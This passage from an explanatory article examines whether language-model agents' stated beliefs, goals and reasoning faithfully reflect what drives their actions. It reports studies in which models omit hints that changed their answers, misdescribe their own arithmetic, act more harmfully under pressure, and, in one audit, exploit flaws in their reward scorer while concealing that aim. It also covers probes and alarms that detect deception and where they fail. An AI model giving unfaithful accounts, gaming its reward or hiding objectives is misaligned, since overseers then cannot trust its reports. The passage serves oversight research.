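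Sakib and colleagues treat all these reports as behavioural probes, not as a record of what the model was thinking. The results therefore show that pressure changed what agents wrote, but not that the agents hid something they had in mind. To test whether the form itself caused the harmful choices, the researchers cut it down to the choice of meme and forum. Pressure still raised GPT-5.1's rate of harmful choices by 15.6 points, compared with 21.7 with the full form. For Gemini 3 Flash, the increase was almost identical with either form. The models could therefore choose without filling in the other fields, whereas a BDI agent would do nothing without its beliefs and goals.

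They also trained a small model to approve or block each decision using the written fields, the meme and the forum's rules. It was right 97.5% of the time, but its input included the label for the meme's harm category, which determined the correct answer, so the accuracy isn't evidence that the written reports are enough to catch harmful choices.

### Do models state what drives their answers?

Other experiments test faithfulness more directly by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39%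 of the time.

This is stronger evidence than a word count, because the researchers know that the hint changed the model's answer. But the test is narrow, and the models are now old. A model that can answer a question from memory doesn't need to write out its reasoning, so it can easily leave out the hint. Reasoning may be harder to omit in a long task where the model has to write down intermediate results to use them later.

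A model can also give the wrong account of a correct calculation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimates the total while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, however, the model describes carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. That explanation would mislead someone looking for a fault in how the model adds.

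### Reading beliefs and goals from the inside

Developers with access to the model's internals can examine its *activations*, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text, instead of relying on what it writes. Lindsey and colleagues found something close to a stored intention in the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model activated a representation of "rabbit" before it began the next line, which then ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed the representation, the line ended in "habit" instead.

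Like deleting `motor(working)` in the heating agent, that intervention shows that the internal state affects the output. The heating agent's developer chose where to store the belief, but Lindsey and colleagues had to search for the representation and interpret it. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

An approach that needs less compute is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to recognise a pattern in the activations. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained one to recognise deceptive answers by Llama 3.3 70B. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers, but they still considered it insufficient as a defence. Despite the label "deception", the probe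 may have learned a pattern that merely accompanies deception in the examples.

Goals are harder to find because the developer may not know what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find it. Many developers who build agents on a commercial model also can only exchange messages with it.

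### Can an unfaithful report still help?

One reply is that a developer doesn't need an agent's reports to be faithful in order to predict what it will do. If an agent nearly always writes "high risk tolerance" before it posts a harmful meme, the phrase is a useful warning whether or not it influenced the choice. This fits Wortham and colleagues' view that a model of an agent only has to predict well enough to guide a decision. Sakib and colleagues likewise consider the reports valuable because they can be compared with the agent's choices.

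A developer can test this with logged decisions:

1. Have the agent write its report before it acts, and hide the action.
2. Predict the action from the situation alone.
3. Predict it again with the report as well.
4. Compare the two error rates on decisions that played no part in setting up the predictions.

The report is useful to the extent that it reduces the error. The developer should leave out the part that names the chosen action, because it would give away the answer. It also makes sense to repeat the test under the conditions that worry the developer most, because the correlation can change.

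Based on the MemeEconomy figures, an alarm that went off whenever GPT-5.1's Belief field named a harm or a risk would catch every harmful choice in the ordinary condition. Under pressure, the agent makes about 61 harmful choices in 100 rounds, and the alarm would miss 35 of them. A developer who had tested the alarm only in ordinary conditions would therefore trust it too much under pressure. The developer would also need to know how often it would go off before harmless choices, which the published figures don't show.

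Even when an agent's stated beliefs predict its actions well, correcting them may not change what it does. To find out whether a stated belief affects the action, a developer can change it and let the model continue from there. Suppose a heating agent run by a language model writes that the window is open. The developer could replace this with "the window is shut", keep everything else the same, and run each version many times. If the agent tries to shut the window equally often in both, correcting that sentence won't fix its behaviour. The sensor reading may still be in the prompt, and the model may be responding to that.
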